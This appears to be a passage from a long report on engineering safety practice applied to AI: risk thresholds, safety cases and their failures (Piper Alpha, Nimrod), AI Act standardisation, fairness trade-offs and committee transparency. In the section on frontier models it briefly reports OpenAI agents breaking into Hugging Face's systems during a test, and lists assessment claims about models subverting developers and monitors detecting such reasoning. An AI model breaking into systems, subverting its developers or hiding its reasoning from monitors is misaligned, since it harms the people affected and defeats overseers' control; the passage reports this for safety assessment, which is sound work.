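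Researchers can test how often an agent refuses to help criminals, but the agency may have no data on how many criminal groups will ask for help. Touzet and colleagues point out that most published risk estimates measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk model rather than its result. Carlucci and colleagues rejected all numerical models for loss of control over AI, where hardly any step has a track record.

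### Thresholds and rough estimates

Under one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues propose, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Aviation already has such a limit. Rabanser and colleagues describe the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

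If the limit for payment outages were one every 50 years, the agency's central estimate of one every 100 years would meet it, but the upper end of its range, one every 15 years, would exceed it. A threshold therefore has to include how confident the regulator needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini similarly treat every reliability claim as a claimed rate together with the confidence in it.

Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. They want research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove, because current models provide no such guarantees. Until such systems exist, an agency can get some guarantees from simple rules outside the model, such as the 28-day wait before a suspension.

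Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect regard calculating probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini reply that disputes over which safety practices are better are really about how often accidents will follow, and that probability is the natural way to express this. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before launch, they count that as a benefit of the method.

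Their reply is convincing for decisions that someone has to make anyway. An agency that launches without an estimate has still accepted some level of risk, but nobody outside the agency can tell what that level is or dispute it. A police officer who reads an estimate of "ten groups a year" can object that the real number is closer to fifty. However, a minister may see "once a century" without its range and mistake it for a measurement, so the agency should publish the range and mark every step for which it has no data.

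Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. According to Pan and colleagues, collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how much people used the system, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. In the California tests, Waymo had the most exits from autonomous mode, with 224 compared with 58 for Zoox. But Waymo drove much further, and its rate was only 0.083 exits per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. That comparison is possible only because California requires companies to report their mileage. A code for AI agents could similarly require operators to report how many tasks an agent performed and how many went wrong.

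## Can a written safety argument do the work of a code?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a design code, an engineer shows that a beam passes checks chosen by a committee. In a safety case, the developer or operator chooses the checks and must persuade a reviewer that they are the right ones. This makes safety cases attractive for systems that no committee has written rules for, including most AI decision systems.

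### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that explains why that kind of evidence supports that kind of claim. The writer of a safety case divides the top claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support directly, and lists the assumptions. A careful writer also lists the remaining doubts.

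Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles show claims, parallelograms show the reasoning that breaks them into smaller claims, and circles show evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

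A fragment for a hospital model that warns of sepsis might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | On the adult wards, at least as many sepsis patients get treatment in time with the warning as without it |
| Argument | Patients get treatment in time if the model warns early and a doctor comes, or if staff notice the illness without a warning |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model warns early in most cases |
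| Evidence for 1 | It did so in 410 of 500 past cases at this hospital |
| Sub-claim 2 | A doctor comes within an hour of a warning |
| Evidence for 2 | Doctors did so for 57 of 60 warnings in a two-week trial on one ward |
| Sub-claim 3 | Staff still notice half the cases that the model misses |
| Evidence for 3 | A training course and a written policy |
| Assumption | Next year's patients resemble the past ones |
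| Stated doubt | Doctors may stop hurrying once they learn that nine in ten warnings are false |

The third sub-claim looks weakest, because a policy shows only what the hospital told its staff to do. But suppose that before the hospital installed the model, 70 of every 100 sepsis patients got treatment in time. If all three sub-claims hold, the number rises to

82 × 0.95 + 18 × 0.5, or about 87.

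If staff notice none of the cases that the model misses, the figure is still 78. If the model warns early in only 50 cases instead of 82, the figure is about 72. But if doctors come promptly to only 70% of warnings, it falls to 66, and the top claim is false. The break-even point is a prompt response to about 74% of warnings.

The second sub-claim is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Its result of 57 out of 60 is good, and luck alone would not explain it, but the trial ended before the doctors had much experience of false alarms. The hospital would learn more from recording response times for six months than from testing the model on another 500 old cases.

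If the hospital had put "410 of 500" directly under its top claim, with no written argument between them, a reader could easily have missed that a doctor still has to come. Feakins and colleagues criticize a template for AI models with the same gap, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

### Piper Alpha

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread much more widely after the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when the other pump stopped. Gas leaked and exploded, connected pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire, and 167 men died.

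Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He thought the existing rules encouraged operators to comply with detailed requirements instead of examining their own hazards. Regulations that followed in 1992 required each operator to make its own safety case for its platform and get the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, to accept it.

In British practice, the operator must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it may stop when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a second on-call doctor would cost the sepsis hospital £200,000 a year and save two lives a year, the hospital should clearly pay. If a third would save one life in fifty years for the same annual cost, that would be £10 million per life, and the hospital could reasonably refuse. The hospital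 has to write these estimates down, so a reviewer can dispute them.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

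In 2009 the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published his review of the Nimrod loss. He found that the safety case was full of errors, had missed the main dangers and was practically worthless as protection. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

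He still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones, renamed "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. The Ministry of Defence considered that change and rejected it. British safety engineers now use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that the problem with the Nimrod's safety case is inherent in the method. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, and start early enough to change the design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that writing safety cases would make AI companies reason worse, and that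 they should focus on collecting evidence instead.

Defenders reply that a good safety case includes a search for its own faults. In Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, the case's writers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. They add each defeater to the argument, then refute it, change the system, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The case is ready only when no remaining doubt could reasonably change the decision. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so that a later reviewer can check the refutations.

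Assurance 2.0 also assesses evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose the claim is that a hospital's doctors respond promptly. The hospital is likely to have a written policy on prompt response whether or not they do. If the chance of finding such a policy is 95% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, finding one multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A reviewer who started at 50% would move to 51%. Six months of good response times might have a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, so they would multiply the odds by 18 and move the reviewer from 50% to about 95%. These probabilities are guesses, but estimating them makes it harder to fill a safety case with documents that would exist even if the claim were false.

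This helps when an author is careless, but less when an author wants to launch the system. That author can list easy defeaters and refute them all. The usual remedy is independent challenge, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser and its safety case was still flawed. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had limited effect. A challenger therefore needs time to read the case and enough power to stop the project, which the notation does not provide.

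### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little direct evidence of how well safety cases work. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. Interviews can show that engineers find safety cases useful, but people who have spent months on one have reasons to think well of it. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. But operators also changed their equipment, training and management in those years, and disasters of that size were already rare, so it is hard to know how much safety cases contributed.

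A reviewer also cannot rely on a calculated confidence score. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results. Advocates of these methods had mostly supported them with an example in which the answer looked sensible.

The Nimrod example suggests a simpler measure, which is whether writing the safety case led anyone to change the system. A hospital that began recording response times because of a doubt it stated in its case has gained something, even if nobody can yet count the lives saved. If a case took a year to write and led to no changes, the system may have been excellent already, but a regulator should look more closely.

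### A standard without a pass mark

A design code records lessons from earlier failures for people who weren't there. A company that writes its own safety case from scratch may leave out a hazard that another company discovered years before. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, deals with this by listing what a safety case has to address. The standards and testing organisation UL published it in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting.

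The standard consists largely of prompts. A developer has to consider, for example, how the vehicle recognises people in unusual clothing or postures, what it does when dirt covers a sensor, and how the company knows that mechanics carried out the maintenance its safety argument relies on. Some prompts are mandatory. A developer may set others aside, but must explain why they don't apply.

Under UL 4600, the developer chooses the safety criteria and defends them. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, number of test miles or design method. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to show whether a claim still holds. For the sepsis warning, one indicator might be the share of warnings that a doctor answers within an hour. If the hospital acted whenever this share fell below 80%, it would have some margin before the break-even point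 of 74%.

The list makes omissions less likely, but it sets no pass mark, which limits how a regulator can use it. One hospital might set its limit at 80% and another at 60%, and both could cover every topic on the list. An assessor could object that 60% defeats the top claim, but would have to work that out from the argument because there is no clause to cite. A building inspector has a much easier job because they can check a design against a table of loads.

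### Arguments made for AI

AMLAS, published by researchers at York in 2021, gives some of the most detailed instructions for safety cases that involve machine learning. Developers build the argument in six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a reusable argument pattern and a list of evidence to collect. At the hospital, developers would base the requirement for early warnings on what doctors need to treat patients, and would then have to show that the data include enough patients of each relevant kind. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

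The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed in 2025, combines these methods with an argument about ethics. A balanced case covers safety together with matters such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace one to another, and a grounded case follows established practice, such as requiring more evidence where the risk is greater. In the sepsis example, a balanced case would identify which patients make up the 18 missed in every 100. The model might miss 40% of cases in a group that makes up about a quarter of patients with sepsis and 10% in the rest, which still averages about 18%, and the fragment above would not reveal the difference.

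Lee and colleagues looked for what such arguments have in common. They selected 112 studies, most of them about AI, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and built reusable templates from those types. They also wrote patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that developers discover only by testing, evaluation without known correct answers, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts.

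The second problem matters for that system because nobody has a list of the bids that deserved to win. Its developers are likely to argue that it is no worse than the human evaluators. Lee and colleagues point out that the people or software used as the baseline in such comparisons were often never formally certified themselves. The top claim for the sepsis warning has the same weakness. If comparable hospitals treat 90 patients in 100 in time, "no worse than 70" is a poor standard, however well the hospital supports the claim. The templates are meant to close gaps such as comparisons without a stated threshold and test results without any criterion for their quality.

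Updates are the other difficulty. If a hospital builds its warning on another company's language model, that company may change the model without notice, and the 410 out of 500 was then measured on a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues want developers to link claims to live measurements and reopen the argument when the system changes. Their review shows what people write in safety cases for AI, and the templates should make those cases easier to compare. They scored the studies they reviewed for quality and relevance, but could not score them on whether the systems later proved safe.

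### Frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make for the safety of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommended safety cases for both company policy and government regulation. It treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

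Feakins and colleagues think research on AI safety cases has adopted the term but left out much of the practice. In older industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Many AI proposals focus on the decision to release a model, and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step. They also question why a hazard should count only if it could cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, a sepsis warning system that delayed treatment for ten patients a month would probably never need a safety case.

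Feakins and colleagues' criticism is largely right about scope, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft engineer can usually predict how a thicker wing spar will behave, whereas the developer of a language model often has to test the model to learn what a training decision did. A safety argument for AI will therefore rely more on behavioural tests, even if it covers the model's whole life. Their own example divides the controls into those used during development, at deployment and after deployment. It shows where evidence would go but does not establish that any actual model is safe.

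OpenAI has since proposed applying the argument at an earlier stage, during training. In a test in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The documentation it would require may therefore fall short of a safety case.

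The procedure addresses Leveson's criticism. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report on the guidelines, someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

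The veto gives this dissent more force than QinetiQ's approval had, if the leaders are willing to use it. But they all work for the company that wants the model, and the dissenter works for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public.

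OpenAI also engaged four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors would detect it.

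These read like the sub-claims of a safety case, and the last supports the two before it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, a clean test result and a clean record of internal use would both be much weaker evidence. So the fourth claim deserves the most effort, as the doctors' response did at the hospital. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

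### From arguments to rules

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn parts of successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose, because a safety case is meant to fit one system in one setting and to change with it.

A written safety argument, or safety case, suits a new kind of system. Nobody knew enough about large steel columns in 1907 to write a good rule for the Quebec Bridge, and a demand for explicit reasons might have led someone to question its assumed weight. But many hospitals will install sepsis warning systems. If fifty of them write safety cases and most turn out to depend on how quickly doctors respond after the first few months, there is little point in making the fifty-first rediscover this. A code could require it to record response times and act when they exceed a limit. The hospital would still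 have to write a safety case for whatever is unusual on its own wards.

Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved safety cases that oversight bodies could search and compare, which would help regulators find such repeated weak links. The registry would be most useful if it also recorded what happened after approval, since fifty similar arguments could all contain the same mistake. Somebody would still have to decide whether the limit should be 75%, which barely keeps the top claim true, or 90%, which would require more doctors at the hospital.

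## Who decides what a standard for AI decisions should demand?

A code that requires hospitals to respond promptly to sepsis warnings has to set a time limit, and somebody has to choose it. In the European Union, legislators have left many such choices to committees of experts. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes broad duties on developers of high-risk AI systems, and the committees write standards that turn those duties into detailed requirements.

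### From a law to a standard

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing borrowers among the high-risk uses. The Act also covers software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so it would probably apply to the benefits office's flagging model. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 9 requires its developer to reduce the risks until the remaining ones are acceptable, but neither article gives a number.

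Since 1985, EU legislators have deliberately limited many product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission describes the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a request to European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The public can comment on a finished draft, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks whether it satisfies the law and the request. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

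If a developer follows the standard, authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Other developers may comply in their own way, but they have to demonstrate that they do, much like a designer who replaces one of EN 1990's Application Rules. Most companies will presumably follow the standard because it is easier, so its writers have a large say in what "appropriate" means.

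### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. Duties for uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

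The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, adds that the Commission published the reference through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The European Parliament lists the other standards as still in development. Developers have less than fourteen months between the first reference and the first set of duties, and most of the standards they need are unfinished.

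The committees had no power to change the law, but their delay gave legislators a reason to change it. Instead of waiting, the Commission could write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Mondaq reports that the duties will cover a system in service before those dates only if its design later changes significantly, and that it is unclear how the new dates affect public authorities. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside the rules by not changing its design significantly, which gives it a reason not to improve the model.

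### Quality management and pass marks

Article 17, which EN 18286 covers, requires a developer to document procedures for designing and testing a system, managing its data and risks, controlling modifications, monitoring it in use, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The developer must also set out which managers and staff are responsible.

Suppose two companies sell flagging models to benefits offices. The first decides that its model may wrongly flag at most 5% of lawful claims, and the second allows 30%. Both write down their target, test against it, investigate complaints and keep records. An assessor of quality management could approve both companies, because both do what they planned to do. The second model might still violate Article 15, but the article only requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standard on accuracy isn't finished. A structural engineer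 can't choose the target in this way. A beam fails the check if its design load effect exceeds its design resistance, however well the engineer has documented the work.

EN 18286 is therefore a management standard, not a design code. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI, is also a management standard. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation may leave one out if it explains why. An independent body can certify that the organisation meets the standard, but the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

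The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and managers usually apply that to their organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. If the claimant loses her flat after a wrongful suspension and the benefits office only has to send a letter of apology, the suspension might be a small risk to the office's objectives but a serious one under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the effects on individuals and society, but it lets the organisation decide how much those effects matter.

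A comparable document in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. NIST groups the work into four functions: "govern" (set policies and responsibilities), "map" (work out a system's context and whom it could affect), "measure" (assess the risks) and "manage" (act on them). NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation decides how much risk to accept unless a law or regulator has already set a limit.

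| Document | What it mainly governs | Who sets the pass mark | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 1990 | The strength of a structure | A committee, with national authorities making the final choice | Usually has building law behind it |
| EN 18286 | How a developer organises its work | Mostly the developer, within the Act's broad terms | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation | No presumption under the AI Act |
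| NIST framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | The organisation, unless a law does | Voluntary |

Management standards can still prevent harm. The Quebec Bridge company had no experienced bridge engineer as its chief, and a check on who was responsible for what might have exposed this. In the ultrasound story, a supplier that monitored its product in use might have learned about the new scanner. But Article 17 applies to a system's developer, and the imaginary benefits office was only using the model. Much of what went wrong happened there, such as suspensions before hearings and tribunal decisions that nobody passed on. The Act gives such users separate, lighter duties.

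The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards describes something closer to a design code. It calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests that other people can reproduce, and requirements about the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet the last criterion because Article 17 is about the company. The unfinished standards on matters such as data and accuracy could meet it, so they will show whether Europe gets a design code for AI. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

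### Two fairness criteria that conflict

If a committee set a numerical limit for fairness, it would first have to decide what to measure. In a hypothetical example, the benefits office has 10,000 claimants in steady jobs, 10% of whom are overpaid, and 10,000 in irregular work, 20% of whom are overpaid. Its model catches 75% of the overpaid claimants in each group.

| | Steady jobs | Irregular work |
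| --- | --- | --- |
| Overpaid claims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lawful claims | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct flags | 750 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful flags | 450 | 900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Share of lawful claims flagged | 5% | 11.25% |

The model is fair by one criterion, because a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. It fails a second criterion, which requires it to flag lawful claims and miss overpaid ones at the same rates in both groups. A lawful claimant in irregular work is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in a steady job.

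Better training data won't remove the conflict unless the model becomes perfect. Let p be the share of claims that are overpaid, v the share of flags that are correct, and d the share of overpaid claims that the model catches. Then

share of lawful claims flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

If v and d are the same in both groups, the wrongful-flag rates can differ only through p / (1 − p). That ratio is 0.11 for steady jobs and 0.25 for irregular work, so the wrongful-flag rate is 2.25 times as high for irregular work. The two rates are equal only if both are zero, so the model either makes no wrongful flags or catches nothing.

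The office could require stronger evidence before it flags someone in irregular work. Suppose this reduces the flags in that group to 1,100 correct and 400 wrongful. Lawful claimants in both groups then have a 5% chance of being flagged. But a flag is correct 73% of the time for irregular work and 62.5% for steady jobs, and the office catches only 55% of the overpayments in irregular work. The change spares 500 lawful claimants an investigation, but the office misses 400 overpayments that it would otherwise have caught.

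This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as White people. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues then proved that criteria like these cannot all be met when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

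A statistician can calculate the 500 and the 400 but has no special authority to decide which matters more. The answer depends on how bad it is to investigate an innocent person and on what the public money would otherwise pay for. If the groups were ethnic groups instead of types of work, using a different threshold for each might also be illegal. The objection to private standards committees is that they would settle such questions as if they were technical.

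The reliability targets in structural codes involve value judgements too. But a stronger beam protects everyone in the building, while the benefits office can protect one group from suspicion only by making somebody else worse off. And the national authorities that make the final decision on reliability targets answer to a government.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21, and outsiders cannot easily find out whom those experts work for. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics on how many members come from industry, and that the list of members does not include professional affiliations. It cited a March 2025 survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the Commission, the survey shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more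 than half of the committee.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. The survey does not refute this. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's summary omits the response rate. If, for example, 100 of 250 members answered and 55 of those came from outside industry, the share of all members from outside industry could be anywhere from 22% to 82%. The "independent" experts may also include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. A count of members doesn't show who has the time to attend every meeting and write the drafts.

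The Commission replies that the work requires highly technical expertise from industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to have engineers from AI companies help write them, because someone who has never trained a model might write a test that nobody can carry out. But it is a weaker reason to let those engineers decide how many lawful claimants an office may wrongly accuse.

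Four EU-funded organisations represent other interests. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for their work on all standards, not just those on AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still make it hard for them to contribute. Other groups also take part, such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

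Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems in drafts, but they can't vote and don't write the text.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The group wanted the committee to publish its members' affiliations, its minutes and its working documents. CEN and CENELEC's policy is to keep working documents within the organisations involved. Under their code of conduct, participants who use unminuted information from a meeting must not reveal who else attended, or whom those people work for, without consent.

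The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards at issue. The Commission accepts this for finished standards, but argues that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. It also argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold the copyright in their standards. By this reasoning, the public's right to read EN 18286, gained in October 2026, does not extend to finding out who argued for which clause.

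Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, so the effect of the request depends on the Commission's response.

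The Commission had already rejected one possible remedy, applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It objected that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning people with an interest, but a committee could instead publish each member's employer and paying clients and still let everyone take part. Members might speak less freely if minutes named them, so the committee could record the arguments for a clause without attributing them.

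People should be able to see the arguments early, because a standard is hard to challenge later. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. But it is difficult to prove that a given error rate fails to satisfy a law that requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

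### Who else could set the limits

Standards committees could set rules only for measurement and disclosure. A standard might require the benefits office to publish the error rate from its monthly payslip checks, separately for people with steady and irregular work. Legislators would then decide whether to limit the error rate to 5% and whether the limit should be the same for both groups. Committee members would work on what they know best, and voters could see who had chosen the limit.

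This division is imperfect, because the choice of what to measure can hide harm. If a standard let the office count only successful appeals, the office could report the 9% error rate from the earlier example instead of the true 30%. Legislators may also avoid choosing a limit. A minister who sets it at 5% publicly accepts that 50 of every 1,000 suspensions may be wrong, and can avoid that commitment by asking only for "appropriate" accuracy. Even without a limit, a published error rate of 30% gives journalists, courts and claimants something to dispute.

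More people could also take part in writing the standards. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole European standards system. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency requirements. The Commission also wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, and to let companies use some intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is finished. Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal.

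A shorter process would probably help groups that can't afford to attend meetings for six years. Letting companies rely on intermediate results is riskier, since an unfinished text could take legal effect before the public has commented on it. Wider participation would also make the committee better informed. Someone who has helped claimants with appeals would know that most wrongly suspended claimants never appeal. But neither this person nor an engineer from a technology company has a public mandate to choose between the 500 lawful claimants and the 400 overpayments.

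NIST has shown that a more open process is possible. It published drafts of its framework and the comments on them, and the final version is free to download. Its task was easier than JTC 21's, because a voluntary framework without pass marks gives people less to dispute. Disputes may grow as laws begin to refer to the framework. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can use substantial compliance with NIST's guidance as part of its defence. An organisation that sets a lax risk tolerance and follows it carefully might then gain some legal protection from a framework that wasn't designed to assess the tolerance itself.

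Sector regulators could set the limits instead. EASA already does something similar in aviation by refusing, for now, to approve learned components at the two most critical levels. A regulator can adapt a limit to the consequences of an error. In a benefits system, it might allow more errors when a flag leads only to a letter asking for payslips than when it stops a family's rent money. It can also revise the limit as evidence comes in, without waiting for a new law or another committee vote. But it would have to be independent of the organisations it regulates. A benefits agency often reports to a ministry that also wants the savings, and if that ministry set the acceptable rate of wrongful suspensions, it would have the same reason to be lenient as the companies on the committee.

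## Who answers for a failure, and who investigates it?

If a benefits office wrongly suspends more payments than its regulator allows, somebody has to answer for the failure and somebody has to find out why it happened. In structural engineering, an engineer becomes responsible for a structure by putting a personal seal on its drawings, and can lose the right to practise if the work is grossly careless.

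### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, about a year after the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City opened, two suspended walkways fell into its crowded lobby. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (National Bureau of Standards, 1982) reports 113 dead and 186 injured, while *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) gives 114 dead.

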